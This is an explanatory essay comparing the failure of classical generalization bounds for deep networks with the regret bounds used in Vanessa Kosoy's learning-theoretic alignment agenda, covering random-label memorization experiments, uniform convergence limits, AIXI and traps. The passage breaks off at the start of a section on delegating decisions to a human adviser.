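# What the failure of generalization bounds for deep networks implies for regret bounds in AI alignment

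## What a generalization bound and a regret bound promise

Statistical learning theory studies when a model that fits a limited number of examples will also do well on new ones. Its central results are generalization bounds, which cap the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on its training data. For large neural networks, the classical bounds are true but too loose to be informative. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It relies heavily on a related kind of theorem, the regret bound, which caps the reward an idealized agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start. Whether the failure of generalization bounds is a warning about regret bounds depends on what each theorem assumes and guarantees.

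### Samples, hypothesis classes and the gap

Generalization bounds apply to supervised learning, where a learner receives a sample $S$ of $n$ correctly labeled inputs, each drawn independently with its label from one unknown distribution $D$. The learner picks a predictor $h$ from a hypothesis class $H$, the set of predictors that the theorem allows. *ERM, Finite Classes and the Uniform Convergence Property* (Livni, 2017) gives one example, the class of all axis-aligned rectangles in the plane, where each rectangle labels the points inside it 1 and the points outside it 0.

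The training error $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ is the fraction of the sample that $h$ mislabels. The test error $\mathrm{err}(h)$ is the probability that $h$ mislabels a fresh pair from $D$. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. Hsu (2020), in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, points out that researchers use "generalization error" for both the test error and the gap, although people care about the test error and the classical theory is useful for analyzing the gap. For example, a predictor that labels by coin flip has a gap near zero but a test error of one half.

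If a predictor is fixed before anyone looks at the sample, its training error is an average of $n$ independent zero-or-one outcomes whose expected value is the test error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two errors differ by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. But a learner picks a predictor because it fits the sample, so this bound does not apply to the predictor it picks. Suppose 1,000 predictors all label by coin flip and the sample holds ten examples. With probability about 62%, at least one of them labels all ten correctly. A learner that picks it has a training error of zero and a test error of one half.

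The repair is to control every predictor in the class at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the probability that any predictor in a finite class is off by $\varepsilon$ is at most $2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $h$ in $H$,

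$$|\mathrm{err}(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a class of 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is $\sqrt{(6.91+3.69)/20{,}000}\approx 0.023$. A predictor with a training error of 5% therefore has a test error of at most 7.3%, with 95% confidence, however the learner chose it from the class. The bound would be 0.014 for one predictor fixed in advance and about 0.030 for a million predictors, because it depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Lecture notes from the University of Washington conclude from this that the predictor with the lowest training error has a test error within twice the bound (here 0.046) of the best predictor in the class.

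This proof doesn't require the class to contain a good predictor. Livni distinguishes the realizable setting, in which some predictor in the class has zero error, from the agnostic setting, which drops that assumption. The finite-class bound holds in both.

### Infinite classes and vacuous bounds

The property behind the finite-class bound is uniform convergence: training and test error are close for every member of the class at once. Formally, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is a sample size beyond which, whatever the distribution $D$,

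$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{h\in H}|\mathrm{err}_S(h)-\mathrm{err}(h)|<\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The class of rectangles is infinite, so a bound that uses $\ln|H|$ doesn't help. But rectangles can label any finite set of points in only finitely many ways, and it is enough to count those labellings. The theorem in Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization* replaces $|H|$ with the largest possible number of labellings of $2n$ points, and has somewhat worse constants.

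The VC dimension $d$ (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) controls how fast that number grows. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For rectangles it is four. Four points in a diamond admit all sixteen labellings, but among any five points, a rectangle that covers the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest must also cover whatever point remains. Once there are more points than $d$, the number of labellings grows only polynomially, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap for every $h$ is at most

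$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\Big(d\ln\frac{2en}{d}+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

For rectangles, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 0.18. That is loose, but it is a real limit on an infinite class.

Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels on the sample at hand, on average. For predictors with outputs $+1$ and $-1$ it is

$$\hat{\mathcal R}_S(H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big],$$

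where each $\sigma_i$ is a fair coin flip between $+1$ and $-1$. A class that can match any string of flips scores 1, and a class that can hardly match them better than chance scores near 0. With high probability the test error exceeds the training error by no more than this score plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The score depends on the inputs that actually turned up, so it can be kinder than the VC dimension, which allows for the worst arrangement of points.

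Errors lie between 0 and 1, so a bound that permits a gap of 1 or more is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. A network with $k$ weights, each stored in 32 bits, belongs to a class of at most $2^{32k}$ members, which makes $\ln|H|$ about $22k$. With 10,000 examples, the finite-class bound passes 1 at just over 900 weights, and practical networks have millions or more.

### Agents, environments and regret

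Regret bounds are about an agent that acts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the standard setting. At each step the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands and the observations camera images. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy maps the history to a probability distribution over the next action, and an environment maps the history and the latest action to a probability distribution over the next percept.

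The regret of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ over $m$ steps is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb E^{\pi'}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]-\mathbb E^{\pi}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big],$$

the expected reward of the best policy for $\mu$ minus the expected reward of $\pi$. The essay *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* has a plain version for agents that weigh several hypotheses: regret is how much worse the agent does than one that fully believed the true hypothesis from the start.

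The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. Suppose there are two arms, one paying 0.6 on average and the other 0.5. An agent that alternates between them loses an average of 0.05 per step, or 500 over 10,000 steps, so its regret grows in proportion to time. With good algorithms, worst-case regret for $k$ arms over $m$ steps grows only like $\sqrt{km}$. For two arms, ignoring constants, that is about 141 over 10,000 steps and 1,414 over a million. Total regret keeps rising, but the average loss per step falls from 0.014 to 0.0014.

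Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of steps. A class of environments is learnable if a single agent has sublinear regret in every environment in the class, so that its average regret per step goes to zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) treats sublinear regret as the formal meaning of "the agent learns the environment".

A regret bound can be vacuous too. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret over $m$ steps can't exceed $m$, and a bound above $m$ rules nothing out. A Markov decision process is an environment with a set of states in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. Leike gives the lower limit on worst-case regret in such an environment as $\sqrt{SAdm}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and the diameter $d$ (unrelated to the VC dimension) measures how long it takes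 to get from one state to another. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 100, a bound of that order stays above $m$ until about the millionth step.

Alignment researchers want such bounds because the reward can represent whatever people want from the system, though the guarantee is only as good as the reward chosen. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* gives an admittedly unrealistic example in which the objective is to kill nobody, so a guarantee of a good score is a guarantee of few deaths.

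### What a prior costs

Many regret theorems concern agents that start from a prior, a set of weights $w(\nu)$, one for each hypothesis $\nu$ in the class, which sum to one. The Bayesian mixture $\xi$ is the average of the hypotheses under those weights. It makes a good predictor, and the proof takes two lines. Let $\nu(x_{1:n})$ be the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gives to a data sequence $x_{1:n}$. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every $\nu$ in the class

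$$\xi(x_{1:n})=\sum_{\nu'}w(\nu')\,\nu'(x_{1:n})\;\ge\;w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n}),$$

$$-\ln\xi(x_{1:n})\;\le\;-\ln\nu(x_{1:n})+\ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

The log-loss, $-\ln\xi(x_{1:n})$, is the usual penalty for giving low probability to what happened. The mixture's extra log-loss against any hypothesis is therefore at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the extra loss is at most $\ln 1{,}000\approx 6.9$ in total, however long the sequence. Over 10,000 symbols, that is at most about 0.0007 per symbol.

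The finite-class bound also contained $\ln 1{,}000$, but here the term comes from the prior weight of one hypothesis. The number of hypotheses matters only because the weights must sum to one. Even in an infinite class, the regret against a hypothesis with prior weight $2^{-k}$ is at most $k$ bits.

The inequality holds for every sequence, including those that no hypothesis in the class describes well. One assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the hypothesis class, when one wants the mixture's forecasts to approach the true probabilities and not just to predict about as well as the best hypothesis in the class. As Leike notes, a hypothesis with prior weight zero keeps weight zero whatever the evidence, which is bad if it is true. Realizability is a strong assumption for an agent in the real world. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, argues that a realistic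 agent can usually handle only hypotheses that take little enough computation to simulate, in which case one can no longer assume that the true environment is among them. Her infra-Bayesianism, whose hypotheses are sets of distributions, is one response to this problem.

A forecaster becomes an agent when it uses the mixture to choose actions. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) defines the Bayes-optimal policy as the one with the highest expected reward under the mixture. This policy is optimal on average over the prior, but it can still have high regret in the agent's actual environment.

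An example from Leike, with numbers added, shows the difference. There are 100 possible bandits, all equally likely, each with 101 arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.99. One of the other arms gives 1, a different one in each bandit, and the rest give 0. Over 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 every time and has a regret of 1, whereas an agent that searched for the best arm would lose about 50 in reward on average before finding it. If the agent also values each step's reward 2% less than the previous step's, it never searches, however long it runs, and its regret grows by 0.01 per step. Its regret is therefore linear, even though it is Bayes-optimal and the true environment is in its class.

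### Data that depend on the learner

The agent in that example is a perfect forecaster of everything it sees. It expects 0.99 from arm 1 and gets 0.99, so the log-loss inequality holds with room to spare, and the agent still never finds out which arm pays more. Supervised learning has no counterpart to this, because the distribution $D$ stays the same whatever the learner believes or chooses. An agent's data come from

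$$\mu^\pi(x_{1:m})=\prod_{t=1}^m\pi(a_t\mid x_{<t})\,\mu(e_t\mid x_{<t},a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action and $e_t$ the percept at step $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is the history before it. The policy is one of the factors, so a different policy sees different data.

Good prediction along the agent's own path is therefore only part of what a regret bound requires. Leike shows that an agent that learns to predict well also learns the value of the policy it is following, but in general not the value of actions it does not take. To get low regret, it has to try some of those actions, and it gives up reward by doing so. Regret is also harder to check than test error. A supervised learner can estimate its test error from held-out labelled examples, while regret compares the agent with a policy it did not follow, in an environment it does not fully know.

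Livni proves that every finite hypothesis class is learnable from a fixed distribution, given enough examples. But Kosoy observes that sublinear regret can be impossible for an agent even on a finite class of environments, because an environment may contain traps, which are irreversible transitions after which the agent can no longer get good reward.

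## How the classical bounds failed for deep networks

Consider a small image classifier with 1,649,402 weights that learned from 50,000 photographs. If each weight takes up 32 bits, there are at most $2^{52{,}780{,}864}$ networks with this layout, which makes $\ln|H|$ about 36.6 million. For $\delta=0.05$, the finite-class bound on the generalization gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{36{,}600{,}000+3.7}{2\times 50{,}000}}\approx 19.$$

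The generalization gap cannot exceed 1. The real network's gap was about 0.14, and the bound would fall to that figure only with about 900 million training photographs.

Experiments from 2016 showed that no measure of the class would give a small enough number. Without those experiments, the large number would not be a serious problem, because a better measure might give a smaller one.

### Networks that memorize random labels

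The classifier is a small version of the Inception design, and one of four networks that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained for *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 held-out images in ten categories. They trained the networks with the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error on small batches of examples. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on random labels unrelated to the images.

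The table gives the results without regularization, which is any technique added to discourage overfitting. All four networks had 100% training accuracy with true labels.

| Network | Weights | Held-out accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Held-out accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
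| Three hidden layers, fully connected | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With ten categories, guessing is right 10% of the time. So the same network, with the same training settings, either classified most new photographs correctly or memorized 50,000 meaningless labels, depending only on which labels it was trained on. Memorizing took only a small constant factor longer.

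Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of each image differently and, in another run, replaced the images with Gaussian noise. Training error still went to zero. The networks began to fit the noise sooner than they fit real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images lie further apart. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fit every label, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the random share grew. The networks were evidently learning the remaining signal and memorizing the rest.

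ImageNet is much larger, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network trained on these images with random labels reached a training accuracy of 95.20%, although nobody had retuned the settings for the task. Its held-out accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 59.80% for the same unregularized network trained on the true labels.

### Why no measure of the class can help

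Rademacher complexity is the average score of a class at matching coin flips, so the experiment is close to a direct measurement of it. Suppose a class can label the sample in every possible way. Then for any string of flips $\sigma$ it contains a predictor with $h(x_i)=\sigma_i$ for every $i$, and that predictor scores

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i^2=1.$$

No predictor can score above 1, because each term is at most 1. The best score is therefore 1 for every string, and so is the average over strings, which makes the resulting bound vacuous. The VC bound from the previous section is also vacuous. The class can label those $n$ points in every way, so its VC dimension is at least $n$, and with $d=n$ the bound is about 3.7.

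The experiments covered a handful of random labellings with ten categories, whereas Rademacher complexity is defined over all labellings with two categories. But a network that fits randomly drawn labels can presumably fit most labellings, so Zhang and colleagues put its Rademacher complexity at about 1.

The argument applies to any bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples, including bounds based on measures nobody has invented yet. Such a bound must hold for every distribution, including one with random labels, on which the small Inception network had a gap of 0.90. The bound must therefore be at least 0.90, and it has the same value for the true labels, where the gap was 0.14.

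Some properties of the training algorithm have the same problem. Uniform stability, for instance, measures the most that changing one example can alter the outcome of training. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it doesn't depend on how the data are labelled, so it can't distinguish the run that generalized from the run that memorized.

A network doesn't have to be especially large to memorize. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on any $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates each ($d$ is no longer the VC dimension here). Their network computes

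$$c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\max(a\cdot x-b_j,\,0).$$

The $d$ weights in $a$ turn each input into a single number, and we can choose them so that no two inputs get the same number. We then order the inputs from lowest to highest and place one threshold $b_j$ just below each number. The lowest input activates only the first unit, the next activates the first two, and so on. We can therefore set $w_1$ to give the lowest input its label, then set $w_2$ to give the next input its label without changing the output for the lowest, and continue in order. For example, if three inputs map to 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and labels $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, the weights are 2, $-8$ and 16.

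Each CIFAR-10 image, as cropped for the experiments, has 2,352 coordinates, so 102,352 weights are enough to memorize any labelling of all 50,000 images. The small Inception network has 16 times as many weights. The construction shows only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments showed that gradient descent finds them easily.

The networks had most of their ability to generalize even without regularization, which is traditionally said to explain generalization by confining training to a smaller part of the class. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and random cropping of the images together raised the small Inception network's held-out accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, accuracy was 77.84% with all regularizers on and 59.80% with none, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Regularizers also didn't reliably prevent memorization. With weight decay on, three of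 the four CIFAR-10 networks still fit the random labels almost perfectly, while the fourth, AlexNet, failed to converge. The ImageNet network still fit 91.18% of its random labels with both weight decay and dropout, which disables random units during training.

### Bounds computed from the trained weights

This argument does not rule out bounds that depend on the particular network that training produces. The network that memorized random labels might differ measurably from the one that learned true labels, and the size of the weights was the natural thing to measure. In a linear model with more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector). Zhang and colleagues noted this but were wary of using the norm to explain generalization. On MNIST, a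 set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step cut the test error of such a model from 1.2% to 0.6% while the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, combined norms with margins. A network gives each category a score and picks the highest-scoring one. The margin on an example is the correct category's score minus the highest other score, so a large margin means a confident correct answer. Large margins alone are not evidence that a network will generalize, because multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) therefore calls normalization critical to getting a valid bound.

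Bartlett and colleagues normalize by what they call spectral complexity. For a network with $L$ layers it is

$$R=(\lambda_1\rho_1)\cdots(\lambda_L\rho_L)\,\Big[(q_1/\lambda_1)^{2/3}+\dots+(q_L/\lambda_L)^{2/3}\Big]^{3/2}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$, the spectral norm of layer $i$'s weight matrix, is the most that the layer can stretch an input, and $\rho_i$ is the corresponding limit for the nonlinear function that follows it. Their product over all layers caps how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. The factor in square brackets is a correction that depends on $q_i$, the distance of layer $i$'s weights from a reference matrix chosen in advance, which can simply be zero. With high probability, for every network and every margin $\gamma>0$, the test error is at most

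$$\text{(share of training examples with margin at most }\gamma)\;+\;\tilde O\Big(\frac{\|X\|_2\,R}{\gamma\,n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

where $\|X\|_2$ measures the overall size of the inputs and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Neither the number of weights nor the number of layers appears, except inside logarithms and in the sums and products that define $R$.

When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the unnormalized margins looked much the same for true and random labels. After normalization, the random labels had visibly smaller margins, and so a worse bound. The product of spectral norms also tracked the gap between test and training error. This was real progress, because the measure separated true labels from random ones, which no measure of the class can do. But they used it to compare margin distributions rather than to certify a particular test error,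 and bounds of this family were still far too large for that.

The bound still relies on uniform convergence. Its proof works out the Rademacher complexity of the class of all networks whose norms are below given levels, so the bound holds for all of them at once, including many that training would never produce.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Even a numerically useless bound could be instructive if it rose and fell with test error. It should at least shrink as the training set grows, as test error does. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked this on MNIST with five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide. To make networks trained on different amounts of data comparable, they trained each one until it classified 99% of its training data correctly with a margin of at least 10.

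The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the test error falls by a factor of about 2.7 and the bounds rise by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The bounds rise because the norms in their numerators together outgrow the $\sqrt n$ in their denominators. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$. Older bounds based on the number of weights do improve with more data.

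These figures are for training on one example at a time. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so they don't always grow with $n$. But in the one-example setting, the test error fell while the bounds rose, which suggests that the bounds don't capture what makes the test error small.

### Failure on the smallest possible class

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which no description of the networks that training produces isolates a class small enough to give a useful bound. Choosing a better norm would therefore not fix the bounds in that example.

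Each input in the example has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is $2yu$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise consists of $p$ independent Gaussian coordinates with variance $32/p$, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step on each of the $n$ training examples. Its signal weights are then $2nu$, and its noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

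The classifier is right when its output has the same sign as the label, that is, when the output times the label is positive. The signal always contributes $2nu\cdot 2u=4$ to that product. What the noise contributes depends on whether the weights already contain it. Here are the values if $p$ is 1,024 times $n$:

| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4: correct |
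| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36: correct |
| Training example with its noise flipped in sign | 4 | about −32 | about −28: wrong |

The classifier has zero training error and near-zero test error. But flipping the sign of all the noise in its training sample $S$ produces a new sample $S'$, and the classifier gets every example in $S'$ wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ was exactly as likely to be drawn as $S$.

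Even the best possible uniform convergence bound for this algorithm on this distribution is therefore nearly vacuous, although the algorithm generalizes almost perfectly. Uniform convergence requires that, after setting aside a fraction $\delta$ of all possible samples, every predictor in the class has a training error close to its test error on each remaining sample. Nagarajan and Kolter shrink the class as far as possible, to the predictors that the algorithm outputs on the remaining samples, all with a test error of at most some tiny $\varepsilon$. If both $S$ and $S'$ remain, the predictor learned from $S$ is in the class and has an error of 1 on $S'$, which differs from its test error by at least $1-\varepsilon$. Avoiding this would require setting aside one sample from nearly every such pair, or about half of all samples, but the theorem takes $\delta$ to be at most a quarter.

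The predictor's error on $S'$ is far above its test error, but someone deciding whether to trust a predictor worries about the reverse, a test error well above the training error. Uniform convergence as usually defined is two-sided, so it rules out both. A one-sided version would rule out only the second, and it would hold trivially in this example because every predictor left in the class has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result doesn't apply to hypothetical one-sided bounds. They argue that nearly all existing techniques control both sides, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which penalize the learned model's distance from a prior, are nearly vacuous in their examples. They also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularization.

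Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the construction on a neural network, since a linear model with a million noise coordinates is an odd substitute for one. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. A two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units learned this from between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples, and its test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The moved points follow the same distribution as the originals, but the network misclassified all of them.

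The trained network's decision boundary lies between the spheres almost everywhere, but it bends around each training point far enough to include the point directly opposite on the other sphere. New points almost never land there, so the bends cause very few errors, but uniform convergence counts them in full. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale and intricate on a small one. The sphere experiment supports this for one artificial task, and the linear example proves that such a thing can happen, but neither establishes that it explains why the bounds fail for networks trained on photographs.

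### Comparing measures across thousands of networks

Researchers have also tested how well complexity measures predict the generalization gap in practice, regardless of whether the associated bounds are tight. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) evaluated more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, the standard type for images. Their main analysis used 2,187 designs, covering every combination of seven choices, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three settings each. They trained the networks to about the same low training loss, then checked whether networks with higher values of a measure had larger gaps. They scored each measure by a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

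The correlation with the generalization gap was −0.25 for the VC dimension, largely because deeper networks had smaller gaps. For the spectral bound it was −0.54, so networks with a worse bound tended to generalize better. The path norm, which adds up the strength of all routes through the network from input to output, did better at 0.37. The best of the main measures, at 0.48, was a form of sharpness, which reflects how small a change to the weights can spoil the fit to the training data.

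The result for the spectral bound seems to contradict Bartlett and colleagues, who found that the same kind of quantity tracked the gap closely, but the two studies made different comparisons. Bartlett and colleagues compared true labels with random ones and followed single networks through training, while Jiang and colleagues varied the networks' design and kept the labels true. Telling memorization from learning turns out to be easier than telling a good network from a slightly better one, which is the task that comes up in practice.

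A correlation across many designs can also hide consistent failures on some of them. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, so they scored each measure by its worst case. They tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments, checking whether each measure correctly predicted which network in a pair had the larger generalization gap. No measure did better than chance by this standard, because each had some change to the set-up for which it always predicted the wrong direction. The standard is harsh, and most measures did reliably predict the effect of a larger training set, but they had more trouble with changes to width and depth.

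A measure's behaviour can also depend on details of training that make little difference to the network. In *Position*, a paper on how fragile such measures are, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a standard 50-layer network on pictures of clothing and tracked the path norm as the training set grew. With ordinary gradient descent, the norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily. With Adam, another common training method, at the same learning rate, it was about a million times smaller and both rose and fell. Switching methods hardly changed the test error. One bound from the PAC-Bayes family followed the difficulty of the data, but Zhang and Louis compute it from the chance that random weights fit the training set, not from the weights that training produced.

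### Limits on any bound of this form

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove that no bound computed only from the training sample and the learned predictor can be uniformly tight in the overparameterized setting. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true test error for every learning algorithm and every distribution, and a setting overparameterized if the sample is too small for any algorithm to learn all the distributions under consideration.

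Let $C(h,S)$ be the bound for a predictor $h$ that fits the sample $S$ perfectly. Suppose an algorithm outputs whichever perfectly fitting predictor has the lowest $C$. The true labelling rule $h^*$ also fits perfectly, so the predictor the algorithm outputs has a $C$ no higher than $C(h^*,S)$. By assumption, the algorithm must have a high test error on some of the distributions, and since the bound is valid, the output's $C$ must be high there too. So $C(h^*,S)$ is also high on those distributions, and any algorithm that finds $h^*$ gets a very weak guarantee even though $h^*$ never makes a mistake.

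If the sample is at most half the VC dimension, any such estimate of the test error is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. If a bound also takes the algorithm into account, its accuracy depends on how much the algorithm can learn. For an algorithm that ignores the data and always outputs the same predictor, the training error is a fair estimate of the test error. But if an algorithm can learn a suitable subset of the parity functions, which report whether an odd number of a chosen set of input bits are 1, no estimate of its test error is accurate to within 1/4 on all distributions. According to *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026), the same group extended this result in 2024 to algorithms biased towards other families of nearly unrelated functions.

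These theorems rule out a bound that is tight without assumptions about the data or the algorithm. Much of the classical theory's appeal was that it needed no such assumptions. The theorems don't rule out a tight bound for gradient descent on photographs, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend working on specific pairs of algorithm and distribution. They also concede that it is debatable which published bounds their first theorem covers.

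No later work has fixed the classical bounds. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, weight norms and spectral complexity as vacuous at practical scale. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) states that classical stability bounds can also be vacuous in the high-capacity settings where an explanation is most needed.

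### What the experiments refuted

None of this work found a mistake in a proof. The finite-class bound allows the small Inception network a gap of up to 19, and the observed gaps were 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. The bound's assumptions also approximately held, since the set of possible networks did not depend on the data and the images can be treated as independent draws from one distribution. The bound is uninformative because no experiment could produce a gap above 19.

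The same theory also gives a sharp bound for the same network. The 10,000 held-out images played no part in training, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed predictor applies to them. With 95% confidence, it puts the network's test error within 1.4 percentage points of the measured 14.25%. Held-out tests like this let people rely on deep networks without knowing why they work, which the tests don't explain. Dziugaite and colleagues place held-out testing at the opposite extreme from the VC dimension. Its result is precise but depends on every detail of one network and one distribution, whereas the VC dimension ignores nearly all such details and gets the effects of width and depth wrong.

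The experiments refuted the claim that the theorems explain why networks do well on new data. According to that claim, networks do well because their class is limited enough for uniform convergence to hold. If that were the reason, the gap would have been small with random labels as well as with true ones. Both runs used the same layout, training method and number of examples and differed only in the labels, so any explanation has to involve the relation between the photographs and their true labels.

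## What regret theorems in alignment research prove

The learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy set it out in 2018 and restated it in 2023 in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She wants theorems about an agent before anyone builds it, whereas researchers applied the classical generalization bounds to networks that already worked, to understand why they did.

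With such a theory, researchers could prove within a mathematical model that a particular design is aligned, or at least state a precise and well-supported conjecture, as cryptographers do. A proof would leave only the model's assumptions to check. Those can be false in practice, as when someone using a provably secure protocol chooses their birthday as a password. Kosoy doesn't think experiments can replace the theory, because without a theory it is hard to know whether a result carries over to a new scale, domain or algorithm.

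The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI is a Bayes-optimal agent whose hypothesis class contains every computable environment. It picks the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\;\mathbb E^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big],$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes environment $\nu$. An environment that needs a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight, which is a formal version of Occam's razor. No computer can run AIXI, because some programs never halt and no general method can tell which.

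Like any Bayes-optimal agent, AIXI is optimal only on average over its prior. Kosoy wants a guarantee for each environment, which she calls a frequentist guarantee, because people live in only one universe. Researchers could also use such a guarantee to work out which facts an agent can learn and how much data it needs, which matters if it has to learn what people value. Humans evolved to gather berries and run from lions, yet can also write code and design rockets, and Kosoy takes this as a hint that such guarantees are possible.

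### Why AIXI has no regret bound

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows that AIXI has no regret bound, using an example like this one. An agent has two buttons. In environment 1, button A leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and button B leads to a state that gives 0. In environment 2 the buttons are swapped. The agent can't leave either state once it gets there, and it can't find out which environment it is in before pressing a button.

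If a policy presses A with probability $p$, its expected regret over $m$ steps is $(1-p)m$ in environment 1 and $pm$ in environment 2. The two add up to $m$, so at least one is $m/2$ or more. Regret therefore grows linearly with $m$ in at least one environment, even though the class has only two members and includes the true environment. AIXI's class contains both, because a short program can compute either. If its prior slightly favours environment 1, AIXI presses A, and its regret in environment 2 is $m$.

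Kosoy sees this as a problem with the usual guarantee rather than the agent, since no other agent could do better. But the real world contains traps, so a theory of agents has to deal with them. Most regret theorems assume them away, either by requiring that the agent can get from any state to any other, or by dividing time into episodes that start afresh. Ruling out traps isn't enough for the strongest bounds one might hope for, because getting the reward can still require guessing a long password.

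Traps also make planning hard. Approximating the Bayes-optimal policy in environments with traps is NP-hard, even with only a handful of deterministic hypotheses. An efficient way to do it would also give efficient solutions to a large family of other problems. Nobody has found an efficient method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

### Handing decisions to an adviser

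Kosoy's 2019 paper *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* allows traps in the environment, but at any step the agent can hand the decision to a human adviser and watch what happens. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never walks into a trap and takes an optimal action with at least some minimum probability.

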